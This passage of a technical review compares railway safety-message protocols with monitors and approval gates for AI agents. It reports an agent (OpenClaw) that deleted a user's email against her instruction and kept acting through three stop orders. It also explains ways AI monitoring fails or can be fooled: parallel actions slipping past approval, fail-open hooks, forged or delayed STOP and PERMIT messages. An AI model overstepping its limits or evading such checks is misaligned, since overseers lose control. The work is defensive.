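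A more robust workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records completed work and returns the stored results after a restart. Temporal did not repeat a completed action, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval. A long-running task that sent heartbeats to the engine received the cancellation and stopped. Without heartbeats, the same task completed its action after the run already appeared cancelled to the caller. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, which occurs because the engine delivers cancellations only through the heartbeat exchange.

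### How often language models trigger the leak

The sibling leak requires a model to propose a consequential action together with another call. Khan measured how often models do this on ten tasks, running each model 100 times on each task. GPT-4o did it in 14 per cent of the runs in which it proposed the consequential action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined calls when accessed through one provider, but did so in 8 per cent of classifiable runs through another.

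He then selected three tasks that had produced the pattern and ran them in LangGraph with four different models in control. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. With GPT-4o, this also happened in 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

These figures mainly measure how often the models propose the calls together on tasks chosen for that purpose, not how often approvals fail. Whenever a model proposed them together, the leak followed, because the test program put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. A developer who puts the approval directly in front of that action would get a different result. None of the four models is a current flagship, and newer ones may behave differently.

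Results were milder on an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks. Across 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches that contained a consequential action, and none also contained a harmless read. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. How often it does this seems to depend heavily on the task, because on five tasks that each called for two such actions (for example, deploying software and notifying people), GPT-4o proposed both together in all 500 runs.

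Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop or resume failures from the frameworks' issue trackers. None describes a parallel action that took effect while somebody was deciding. The leak may be rare in practice, or operators may not notice it, and the available evidence doesn't show which.

### A gate outside the framework

As a repair, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that must release every consequential action before it runs. A small wrapper around each tool sends a request with the identifier of the run, a key for the action and a note on whether it needs approval. SoundGate then works through these steps:

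1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, release it.

Like gate-7, SoundGate gives a stop priority over everything else. It detects repeats using a key that identifies the action, rather than a sequence number, so it also catches an action that the framework reruns after a pause. The key can be a fingerprint of the call's arguments or a name that the developer chooses, such as "refund" plus an order number. A chosen name ties the approval to the exact call only if it includes every detail that matters.

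With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action, and neither did the runs in the other two frameworks. Khan also had GPT-4o complete 20 customer-service tasks with immediate approval of every change. SoundGate released all 20 changes and added about one millisecond to each. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the extra message adds little delay when the decision itself is quick.

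The tests of SoundGate's own failures come closest to a test of a safety communication layer. When Khan had not started SoundGate, the wrapper refused the action. When he killed it during a session, the next action did not run. After a restart, SoundGate recovered its list of released actions from a log on disk and refused a duplicate from before the crash. None of the roughly 180,000 malformed inputs released an action.

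Each decision carries a MAC that covers the run, the action and the decision, but not a time stamp. An approval that arrives an hour late can therefore still release an action on hold. Khan showed that a separate timer can prevent this. The timer rejected the action after half a second without a decision, and SoundGate then rejected a valid approval that arrived too late.

Khan's tests also found two bugs in SoundGate itself. If a program resubmitted an action on hold and marked it as needing no approval, SoundGate released the action but kept the old entry, so a later approval could release it again. If a rejection arrived after an action had been released, SoundGate listed the action as both released and rejected. Ordinary tests had missed both bugs, which appeared only when a message was repeated or late. Khan fixed them.

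After the fixes, he compared the program with a formal model of its intended behaviour over 12 million random operations and found no difference. By the usual statistical rule, this puts the probability of a difference below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per operation, with 95 per cent confidence. For an agent that submits 100 actions an hour, the bound is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit of 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, the lowest level. The true rate may be far lower, but this test alone can't establish that the program meets SIL 1. The bound applies only to the mix of operations in the test.

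SoundGate works only if every consequential action passes through it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool acts without permission. Khan reduced this risk with operating-system rules that let a tool connect only to SoundGate, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error. Those network rules don't stop a tool from deleting a local directory, so a coding agent would also need restrictions on file access, which Khan demonstrated separately.

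### What happens when the check itself fails

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call. In an example from Anthropic's reference, the hook detects a forced deletion in a shell command and returns "deny" with a reason. According to Armadillo's *claude code hooks*, another type of hook sends the call to a Claude model for a yes-or-no judgement. This makes the hook a simple AI monitor.

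A hook can also answer with an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. An older copy of Anthropic's documentation gives 0 for success and 2 for an error that blocks the action. Most other codes do not block it. The Prompt Shelf's *AI Claude Code Hooks AGENTS.md Reference Automation 2026* quotes the official warning that Claude Code proceeds after exit code 1, although this is the conventional Unix code for failure. A Python script normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a bug in the safety check can let through a command that the check should have blocked. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, the user gets a notice in the session transcript.

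Hooks that contact a web service are also fail-open by default. Armadillo lists time-outs, failed connections and error responses as events that do not block the action. If gate-7 were such a hook and monitor-2 crashed, the coding agent's calls would run without a verdict. Railway systems are usually designed to treat a missing message as a signal to stop.

Users can apparently change this. claude.nagdy.me, a third-party guide, describes a setting called "onFailure" that blocks the action when a hook fails. It requires version 2.1.295 or later. Users should also set the time limit themselves, because the guides list different defaults. Armadillo lists 600 seconds, and machina.gg's *hooks reference* lists 60.

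A hook can also run in the background while the agent continues. Claude Code then ignores its output, according to machina.gg, although a variant can alert the model if the hook ends with exit code 2. The action may have finished by then. Background hooks are suitable for keeping records, but a hook that has to prevent an action must make the agent wait.

The next table compares these defaults with the two research systems.

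| Situation | Claude Code hook (default) | AgenticRV | SoundGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check takes too long | for a web service, the action runs | the operator chooses | the action stays on hold |
| The check crashes | the action usually runs | the operator chooses | the action does not run |
| The check is unreachable | for a web service, the action runs | the operator chooses | the action does not run |
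| The check runs alongside the action | it can't block the action | it can only trigger a later reaction | the wrapper waits for a release first |

The OpenAI Agents SDK handles time limits better than parallel calls. In version 0.17.7, which Khan tested, the SDK rejects a time limit for a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer discovers the problem before the agent runs. But if one call in a model's turn is waiting for approval, other calls from the same turn can still run.

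Fail-open defaults are practical for many hooks, because a failure in something as minor as a formatting script shouldn't stop a programmer's work. They are a poor choice for a hook that enforces a safety rule, but the software treats both kinds of hook the same way unless the developer configures them differently.

### The results against the seven errors

The table gives the most relevant test for each message error. Several tests cover only a special case.

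| Message error | Test | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Khan resubmitted an action after its release | SoundGate refused it | whether Jiao's sequence check works under real faults |
| Deletion | Khan killed SoundGate before the next request | the action did not run | the loss of one STOP on a working connection |
| Insertion | Ferrando removed the incident identifiers | an approval released a report on the wrong incident | stray messages from other systems |
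| Resequencing | Khan sent an approval after a rejection | SoundGate kept the action blocked | how often messages overtake each other |
| Corruption | Khan sent malformed inputs | SoundGate released no action | altered messages that still have a valid form |
| Delay | Ferrando varied the age of approvals | AgenticRV blocked those more than six steps old | limits in seconds |
| Masquerade | Khan sent decisions without the secret key | SoundGate refused them | theft of the key |

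The open case of message corruption matters for SoundGate because its MAC protects decisions but not requests. If a software fault changed "needs approval" from true to false, the request would still be well formed and SoundGate would presumably release the action. A safety code over the request would detect such a change if it happened in transit.

SoundGate is also vulnerable to a lost STOP, because its protocol has no sign-of-life message. If a cancellation never arrives, SoundGate keeps releasing actions that need no approval. The wrapper can detect a SoundGate crash, but SoundGate has no comparable way to detect that the monitor has stopped sending messages.

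The monitors in these experiments were fixed rules, and scripts issued the approvals and rejections. Neither resembles a language model that takes seconds to reach a verdict, so no one has yet measured the trade-off between false stops and slow reactions.

In a fault-injection test, a small program between monitor-2 and gate-7 would drop, repeat, reorder, alter and delay messages at known rates while the agent works on ordinary tasks. The testers would count the calls that ran without a current PERMIT, the time between each STOP and the last effect of the running job, and the number of unnecessary stops. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one fault in 1,000 wrongly releases a call, they would need about 3,000 independent faults with no wrong releases. Software can run that many trials in a few days, so this test is much easier to run on a coding agent than on a train.

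## Attack experiments on industrial and railway safety protocols

Fault-injection tests drop or change messages at random, but an attacker chooses which message to target, when and how, so error rates calculated for random faults no longer apply. Security researchers have studied how such attacks affect three protocols: PROFIsafe in factories, EuroRadio between trains and control centres, and RaSTA between signal boxes and trackside equipment.

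### Guessing and computing a check value

Suppose monitor-2's messages carry a 32-bit CRC, and a script on the same host can write to the queue. If a memory fault turns HOLD into PERMIT, the old CRC matches the new content in about one case in 4.3 billion. But the script can write PERMIT and compute the correct CRC for it, so the two always match. A longer CRC would not stop the script, because the calculation is public and needs no secret.

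Some protocols include hidden constants when calculating the check bits, such as a connection number that both ends know but never send. This detects stray messages from other connections but is weak against an attacker. A CRC is linear, so an attacker who flips bits in a genuine message can work out which check bits to flip without knowing the constants. An unkeyed hash function, which CENELEC's January 2025 draft calls a manipulation detection code, is not linear, but anyone who knows its inputs can compute it.

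An attacker without the key has to guess the MAC. Doebbert and colleagues estimated how long the MAC must be for IO-Link Wireless, a radio system for factory sensors and actuators. In their design, the receiver rejects a device after three failed attempts until someone reconfigures it. With a 16-bit MAC, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit they apply of 10⁻⁵ per minute. With a 32-bit MAC, the chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

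A short MAC is therefore safe only because the attacker gets so few attempts. Gate-7 doesn't limit attempts, since it discards each bad message and waits for the next one. A script on the same host sending 100,000 guesses per second would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding a valid 32-bit MAC within 12 hours. A 128-bit MAC makes guessing impractical at any realistic rate. Gate-7 could also lock the sender out after three failures, but then anyone able to write three bad messages could stop the session.

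### PROFIsafe

Åkerberg (2009), in *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, explored attacks on PROFINET IO, a protocol for exchanging process data, and on PROFIsafe, which runs on top of it. The attacks took control of safety-critical devices on the network and changed safety data without any of PROFIsafe's safety measures detecting the change.

This doesn't contradict PROFIsafe's error calculations, which cover chance faults, but it means the SIL claim depends on keeping hostile participants off the network. Plants relied on firewalls for that. According to Åkerberg, no other security measures protected the safety traffic once an attacker got past the firewalls. He proposed adding security modules to the two existing protocols. His doctoral thesis, *On Safe and Secure Communication in Process Automation* (2011), presents a method for protecting messages from end to end without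 major changes to the standards.

Pfrang and Meier later presented two more attack techniques against PROFINET IO in *On the Detection of Replay Attacks in Industrial Automation Networks* and studied how to detect them. The PROFINET website now describes security functions for different uses. One of them, Secure Cell, isolates a group of devices with clearly defined boundaries from outside threats. According to the trade article *Additional security measures for PROFINET's proven IT security concept*, a successful attack on one PC inside the cell bypasses this protection.

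Stronger protection is still coming to process plants. PROFIBUS's *Cybersecurity in Industrial Communication Systems* describes plans for a field test of whether different manufacturers' PROFINET security functions work together. In AI monitoring, the host where the agent runs commands corresponds to the PC inside the cell. A firewall around the company's network doesn't protect a queue that the agent's scripts can reach from inside that network.

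### Train-to-trackside messages

*An attack against message authentication in the ERTMS train to trackside communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) examines the three layers of protocols in the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). GSM-R encrypts the radio link, EuroRadio adds a 64-bit message authentication code (MAC), and the application protocol adds time stamps and acknowledgements. The paper describes a way to forge a movement authority, the message that permits a train to proceed.

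Their attack requires a collision, which means two different messages with the same MAC under the same key. The chance that a given pair collides is only one in 2⁶⁴, but the attacker can use any pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. If an attacker observes S sessions with M messages each, the chance of at least one collision is:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−M(M − 1)S / (2 × 2⁶⁴))

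For a single session, this reaches 1 per cent after about 610 million messages.

As Chothia and colleagues note, a well-designed protocol should withstand a collision. EuroRadio doesn't, because it processes all but the last part of a message with DES, an old cipher whose key is short enough to find by trying every possibility. A collision gives the attacker enough information to find one of EuroRadio's three keys this way. The researchers estimated that the search would take 30 minutes of rented cloud computing and cost $48,960. The other two keys remain secret, but train messages can contain optional text, which a forger can choose so that the forged message has the same MAC as a genuine one. The researchers demonstrated the forgery on messages they had generated themselves, not on a working railway.

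An attacker's main difficulty is collecting enough messages. Chothia and colleagues estimate that one train sending 32-byte messages at 10 kilobits per second would take 23 days to reach a 1 per cent chance of a collision. They seem to have confused kilobits with kilobytes, since the 19.5 gigabytes needed would take about 180 days at that rate. Either way, a train normally gets a new session key much sooner, when it starts up or contacts a new control centre. An attacker who monitored all 4,000 trains in a country the size of the UK would have a 1 per cent chance of a collision within 45 days and 50 per cent within eight years. That calculation uses the correct units and assumes ten-hour sessions.

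The researchers discussed the attack with the UK's Rail Safety and Standards Board and Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Both organisations agreed that EuroRadio would not be safe over a connection faster than GSM-R. They accepted that monitoring the whole network was possible in theory, but considered it harder than breaking into a key management centre or bribing train staff. This reasonable reply also applies to AI monitors, where stealing the key from a configuration file is likely to be much easier than attacking the MAC.

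The cheapest remedies Chothia and colleagues proposed are to keep EuroRadio away from high-volume uses and to change keys more often. To keep the chance of a collision over a year to one in a million, they recommend at most 4,496 messages per session. At the traffic rate in their own attack calculation, a train would reach that limit in less than two minutes, although real trains may send fewer messages. They also tested replacement MACs. One of them, HMAC-SHA-256, took less than half the computing time of the current algorithm, but switching would be expensive because every train and control centre would have to be updated at the same time.

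Operators also have to create keys and deliver them to both trains and trackside equipment, which is difficult in practice. Thomas, Ordean and colleagues proposed a scheme in *TRAKS* to simplify this, especially for trains that cross borders. It is unclear how far railways have adopted any of these remedies. The question is becoming more pressing as railways prepare to replace GSM-R with the faster Future Railway Mobile Communication System. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) covers both radio systems.

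The collision formula also helps in planning a monitor's keys. With one sign of life every two seconds, a single link would take about 39 years to send 610 million messages, but 10,000 agents sharing one key would send that many in about 34 hours. Each session should therefore have its own key, which also limits the damage if someone steals one. With a 128-bit MAC, collisions are no longer a practical concern.

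EuroRadio's emergency stop messages carry no MAC, but the message that revokes a stop must pass a MAC check. An attacker without a key can therefore stop a train but can't release it in the same way. Exempting emergency stops puts safety ahead of availability, and false radio-stop signals in Poland have shown how disruptive unauthenticated stops can be. Gate-7 has less reason for such an exemption, because checking a MAC takes microseconds. It should check the MAC on a STOP too, and rely on the time-out if the keys at the two ends no longer match.

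### RaSTA and a compromised signal box

RaSTA, the Rail Safe Transport Application protocol, connects signal boxes with signals, points and train detectors. *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2020) explains that it uses a safety code to guarantee the integrity of messages. Heinrich and three colleagues published a security analysis of the protocol in 2018, and *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (Heinrich, Gölz and colleagues, 2020) described its protection against cyberattacks as limited. Without other security measures, an attacker on the network can suppress genuine messages and inject false ones that the receiver accepts. A single false command could switch a set of points under a passing train.

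Heinrich and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the signal box. A MAC does not protect against this attacker, because the harmful commands come from the authorised sender. Each command may be legitimate in itself and dangerous only because of its timing.

Their defence lets trackside equipment check commands against local conditions. Signals, points and train detectors exchange their current states with their immediate neighbours over a separate, authenticated channel. The receiving device compares each critical command with those states before the command takes effect. In a test on real railway control traffic, the system detected every attack in the researchers' model and raised no false alarms. However, this shows only that the rules handle attacks the researchers had thought of.

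Gate-7 could make similar checks, such as refusing to delete a directory while another job is writing to it, even if it has received a valid PERMIT. This would limit the harm from a compromised monitor without requiring gate-7 to judge whether the deletion is a good idea.

### How the railway standard now treats attackers

EN 50159:2010 required cryptographic techniques wherever designers could not rule out malicious attacks, as on a Category 3 network. Such a requirement is not enough on its own. EuroRadio, for example, has a MAC, but the algorithm is old, and the standard is hard to update as the algorithm becomes easier to break.

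In the January 2025 draft, CENELEC placed the specific cybersecurity requirements for Category 3 networks outside the standard's scope. Application messages on these networks still need protection against unauthorised access. For the details, the draft refers designers to CLC/TS 50701, a European specification for railway cybersecurity, and to IEC 63452, an international standard that was still in preparation. Designers can build the access control into the safety devices or place it outside them. If it is outside, they must use safety techniques to check it.

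The final edition keeps this division but changes the condition for applying it. The draft's scope applied the link to the cybersecurity standards where the risk of unauthorised access was "not tolerable", whereas the 2026 edition applies it where the risk is "not negligible". CENELEC's draft defines a tolerable risk as one that society accepts, and a negligible risk as one so low that further measures would be unreasonable. A risk can therefore be tolerable without being negligible, and under the draft's wording a railway might have argued that such a risk did not require the cybersecurity standards. The final wording rules out that argument and matches the boundary between Categories 2 and 3.

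A developer who borrows only the new railway standard for an AI monitor will get its list of seven message errors but no specific rules for algorithms, keys or updates. The developer also needs a cybersecurity standard for any channel that the agent can reach.

### Whether to combine safety and security

The main argument for separation is that safety and security software change at different speeds. Railways approve signalling equipment for decades of use, while new security weaknesses appear all the time. If the cryptography is part of the approved safety software, each urgent patch may require a new approval. Changes that affect signalling safety need explicit approval from the national safety authority, according to *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling*, and the hardware is often too weak for demanding security software. Heinrich and colleagues therefore support surrounding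 the safety system with a security "shell" that engineers can update without changing the safety system itself.

Doebbert and colleagues also favour keeping safety and security separate, but for a mathematical reason. Encryption can change the pattern of errors that reaches the safety layer, so mixing the two may invalidate existing calculations of undetected errors. They point to an IEC working group's framework for applying safety and security standards together without either undermining the other.

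Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that, with separation, an attacker who gets through the shell finds the safety system unprotected, and they propose adding more layers of defence. The thesis *!secure(system) <=?=> !safe(system)* goes further and argues that engineers can't treat safety and security as independent when they design software. It also concludes that the two are equivalent, which is too strong, because a train that stops when an attacker jams its radio may still be safe even though its security has been breached.

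EuroRadio is better evidence for considering the two together. The attack combined weak radio encryption, an old MAC and optional text in the train messages, so reviewing each layer separately could easily have missed it. The most far-reaching remedy that Chothia and colleagues proposed, which would also be the most expensive, was to merge EuroRadio with the application protocol so that one layer would provide authenticity, integrity and replay protection.

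The case for combining the codes is stronger for monitors of AI agents than for trains. Gate-7 has no decades-long approval to preserve, and its operator can update both ends in an afternoon. A single 128-bit MAC can detect both damage and forgery, with a miss probability far below any SIL target. The designers should still analyse accidental errors and attacks separately, because attacks don't occur at a natural hourly rate.

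Keeping a CRC alongside the MAC may still help with diagnosis. Accidental damage normally makes both checks fail. If the CRC is correct and the MAC is wrong, someone may have altered the message and recomputed the CRC, or the two ends may have different keys. Gate-7 should reject the message in either case, but the operator could use the logged results to decide what to investigate first.

### What a MAC can do for monitor messages

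Any difference between the messages sent and the messages received consists of deletions and insertions. A MAC can stop the insertions if it covers a fresh number that the receiver accepts only once, such as a sequence number or a value the receiver has just chosen. But the receiver cannot recover by calculation a message that an attacker has withheld.

| Message error | Attacker's action | Effect of a MAC with a fresh number |
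|---|---|---|
| Masquerade | writes a PERMIT in monitor-2's name | stops it |
| Insertion | diverts a PERMIT from another session | stops it if the MAC covers the identifiers or each session has its own key |
| Repetition | replays yesterday's PERMIT | stops it |
| Resequencing | delivers a HOLD before the PERMIT that it corrects | stops the old PERMIT, and the gap halts the session |
| Corruption | changes a HOLD into a PERMIT | stops the false PERMIT but only reveals that the HOLD is missing |
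| Deletion | removes a STOP | reveals the loss when the next message arrives |
| Delay | holds back a STOP | reveals the gap if later messages arrive on time |

An equal delay to every message leaves no gap, so gate-7 still needs its time stamp check, and only the time-out reveals complete silence.

On a shared host, the first five rows of the table are correct only if the attacker can't read the key. That requires separate accounts or, better, separate machines. A script that runs under gate-7's own account might also be able to stop gate-7 or start commands without it.

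Deletion and delay are less serious in the factory system that Doebbert and colleagues studied. They rate jamming, flooding and replay as threats to availability but not to safety, because the devices enter a safe state when communication fails. A coding agent's waiting calls also enter a safe state when communication fails, but its running jobs do not.

An attacker can also combine tolerances that designers chose separately. Gate-7 accepts messages up to two seconds old and enters the safe state after five seconds without a valid message. Suppose the monitor sends a sign of life and then immediately a STOP. The attacker delays the sign of life by almost two seconds, so the five-second timer restarts late, and blocks the STOP and all later messages. The job keeps running for almost seven seconds after the monitor sends the STOP and, at 500 files per second, deletes about 3,500 files in that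 time.

Random faults would rarely produce this sequence, but an attacker can produce it every time. Gate-7 can shorten the delay by counting the five seconds from the time stamp in the last valid message instead of from its arrival. If the clocks agree, the attacker then gains nothing by delaying the sign of life, and the job stops within five seconds of the STOP.

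## Accidents and incidents in railways and agent deployments

Experiments and calculations show what can go wrong, but the three case reports below describe failures in real use. Restriction messages failed on a railway line in Wales, stop messages on the Polish network, and hold messages in one person's email account.

### Missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have run without lineside signals since 2011. The radio block centre, a computer in the control centre at Machynlleth, radios each train a movement authority that includes the highest permitted speed. The onboard equipment shows the driver this speed and enforces it. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at the terminal of a second system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 seven restrictions were in place, all on the approaches to level crossings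 where people needed more time to see a train coming.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated what happened next. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) gives this sequence:

1. At some point between a normal restart on 27 September and the evening of 19 October, one part of the GEST software, the Operation thread, stopped working.
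2. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested permission for a stretch of track that it had already released and that another train now held. The radio block centre restarted itself, which was its programmed safe response to such a conflict.
3. The restart erased the seven restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. GEST should have sent them again, but it sent nothing.
4. The GEST terminal showed all seven restrictions as active and unlocked the button for returning the system to service. The signallers resumed normal working at about 23:19.
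5. Trains started at 07:17 the next morning. The first three drivers reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth, and its driver then reported a fault with his display.

No accident resulted, but normal operation did not resume until 15:50. RAIB believes a corrupted database probably stopped the thread, but it can't be certain because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while trying to get the trains running again. Engineers reproduced the symptoms on a replica of the system by stopping the Operation thread, and no other failure they tested produced the same symptoms.

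### Why the message checks passed

Nothing in RAIB's account suggests a fault in the radio messages. The movement authorities came from the right source and arrived as the radio block centre had sent them. A longer CRC, a stronger MAC or a shorter time-out would have made no difference, because the radio block centre computed its check values from data that already lacked the restrictions.

The links inside the control centre also appeared to be working. GEST exchanged messages with the terminal and with the radio block centre every half second, and an alarm would have gone off if either link had failed. But two other threads, one on each side of the Operation thread, sent these messages. Both kept running on the data in their own memory after the Operation thread had stopped, and no timer supervised the Operation thread.

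The terminal's display was wrong for a related reason. The Operation thread sent it restriction data only when something had changed, so a terminal that received nothing kept showing the old restrictions. This is a common weakness of event-driven sending: when no message arrives, the receiver can't tell whether nothing has changed or the sender has stopped working. A system requirement called for the radio block centre to update the display periodically, but the software specification had no matching item.

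Signallers were supposed to catch this kind of error by comparing the display with a printed list. GEST met only SIL 2, but the speed restrictions needed SIL 4, and the designers relied on this comparison to make up the difference. However, the upload and the display both depended on the Operation thread, so a single fault removed the restrictions and disabled the check on them. Neither specification explicitly required separate data paths. According to RAIB, either separate paths or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss.

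A sign of life can therefore reveal this kind of failure, as long as it comes from the component that does the work. For monitor-2, the limit on the age of the model's latest verdict serves the same purpose. An operator's dashboard should also show the state that gate-7 reports and the time of that report, not a stored copy of what the monitor last sent.

The system's defaults mattered too. A train without a movement authority has to stop, but a movement authority without a restriction lets the train run at the line's normal speed. Similarly, an enforcement point that keeps a list of forbidden directories would allow access to them if it restarted with an empty list after a crash. It would be safer for gate-7 to release nothing until it has received either the complete list or an explicit statement that the list is empty.

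After the incident, staff at first re-entered all restrictions by hand after each restart and sent a test train to verify them. The permanent fix was to store the restrictions in memory that keeps its contents through a restart. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the UK rail regulator, reports that this version has been in use since May 2022 and that tests showed the failure could no longer occur. A French high-speed line with the same type of equipment had received this change years earlier, but the supplier had considered it unnecessary in Wales because of the signallers' visual check.

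The claim for the new software's integrity relies on compliance with development standards, including EN 50129. Stewart adds that tests formed no significant part of the claim, since conventional testing can't guarantee how software will behave. Compliance with such standards can't be used to argue for the integrity of an AI monitor's language model.

### False stop signals in Poland

Polish railways use an emergency signal called radio-stop, which halts trains remotely over an analogue radio system. The system has no encryption or authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, so a receiver can't distinguish a railway employee's signal from anyone else's.

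On the night of 25 to 26 August 2023, somebody sent a false emergency signal in Poland's West Pomerania region. The infrastructure operator, PKP PLK, confirmed this in a post reproduced in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. The signal delayed more than 20 train connections, according to Notes from Poland (2023). *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (Matuszewski, 2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in at least four regions over the whole weekend. On Sunday police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, but the signals continued. Reuters reported that they had stopped another 25 trains in four regions by 13:00 on Tuesday, 29 August.

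PKP PLK said that passengers were in no danger, because radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls rail traffic. An outsider could use it to halt a train but not to send one into an occupied section. In a statement published by Radio Kraków, the company's president said the resulting delays to passenger trains ranged from tens of seconds to a dozen or so minutes. He also said that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events, which explains why the company didn't switch it off.

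The danger of a false stop can depend on where the train stops. In April 2025, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) announced the arrest of a man in Wrocław, whom it accused of stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year and creating a risk of a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). PKP PLK had an interest in reassuring passengers, and ABW in stressing the seriousness of the offence, so neither assessment settles how dangerous such stops are. Stopping a coding agent can also be more dangerous at some points than others, such as partway through moving a database.

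In the railway catalogue, the signals are a clear case of masquerade, and the obvious defence is message authentication with a fresh number. The president said the system was misused relatively often, and *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit of disruption from false signals between 2020 and 2023. The difficulty was replacing the equipment. The president estimated that switching to digital devices would cost about 200 million zloty, with train operators paying much of it. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry still could not give a completion date. The railway can switch off the analogue system completely only when the new digital radio is working (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). That radio had been installed on about 1,600 km of line, and the current project covers about 13,800 km. As a stopgap, PKP PLK planned to start studying a stop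 signal that would be harder to imitate.

Besides authenticating messages, an agent's designers can limit the damage from a forged STOP in two ways. If the stop channel can't carry permits, as in Poland, a forger can cause delays but can't release an action. If each STOP names a single session, one forged message can't halt a company's entire fleet of agents.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

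OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, wrote on X that it had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the model's context to make room for more text. Her instruction was lost in the process. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then ordering it three times between 6:01 and 6:03 to stop while it went on issuing commands to delete messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

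The extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. The posts Willison quotes give no number. The cause is also uncertain because the explanation comes from Yue, who called her account incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed something.

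If Yue's explanation is right, the agent received her original instruction intact and lost it later, and the railway catalogue doesn't cover losses after reception. The three orders to stop are harder to classify. The software may have queued them until the agent finished its current series of commands, which would count as delay. Or the model may have had them in its context and carried on anyway, which would not be a message error. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, but a record of the model's input at 6:02 could.

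The case shows that a hold stored only as text in the context can fail in ordinary use, and that a typed order to stop may have no effect for several minutes. If every deletion had needed a PERMIT from gate-7, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without deleting anything, provided it had no other route to the mail account. The case gives little evidence about how an agent would treat a monitor's messages, because the sender was a person typing into a chat, and a monitor's messages might arrive in a different format or with a higher priority. It also can't be used to judge enforcement points, because none of the accounts mentions one.

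For a similar reason, the weeks of success in the test inbox were weak evidence. If the size of the inbox triggered the failure, the fault was systematic, and more weeks with a small inbox would not have revealed it. A useful test would have filled the context until compaction occurred and then checked whether the hold still worked.

### The cases against the seven errors

The table splits the three cases into six events, because different parts of the same incident can belong in different categories.

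| Event | Closest message error | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian line: GEST doesn't resend the restrictions | deletion, but only under the broader definition | a timer that supervises the Operation thread |
| Cambrian line: the terminal shows old restrictions as active | none, because GEST sent no update | a separate data path, with the age of the data on the display |
| Cambrian line: trains receive movement authorities without restrictions | none | a check that the radio block centre has a complete list |
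| Poland: outsiders send radio-stop signals | masquerade | authentication with a fresh number |
| OpenClaw: the instruction to wait disappears | none | a rule in code outside the model |
| OpenClaw: orders to stop have no effect | delay if the software queued them, otherwise none | a stop command that ends the agent's process |

The classification in the first row depends on which messages are used for comparison. The railway committee compares the messages received with those that would have arrived if nothing had failed, and by that standard the missing upload is a deletion. Nothing was deleted from the messages actually sent, so sequence numbers added by the communication thread would have shown no gap. That thread never had the restrictions to send.

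Only the Polish case fits the catalogue without qualification. Railways already use defences against the other six errors, and when a defence catches a repeated or corrupted message, there is usually no accident to investigate. Accident reports therefore contain a disproportionate number of failures that the defences don't cover, and they don't show that the other six errors are rare or that the defences are unnecessary.

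### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

A failure rate needs a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or messages sent. On the Cambrian lines, the system was in service for about 58,000 hours between full commissioning in March 2011 and the incident. One known loss of restrictions in that time gives a rough rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but with a single event the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. Even the lower end is about 40 times the general SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

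That figure isn't a fair estimate for this line and can't be applied to other railways, since the line was included only because it failed. Including lines with similar equipment and no incident would lower the rate. Counting any earlier loss that no driver noticed would raise it. Such a loss is possible, because three out of four drivers reported nothing on the morning of the incident.

Failures that stop a train or an agent are also easier to notice than failures that let it continue. Dozens of halted trains make the news, while a train that passes a level crossing too fast may leave no trace outside its data recorder. A user soon notices an agent that keeps pausing, but may never learn of a lost STOP message if the job did no harm.

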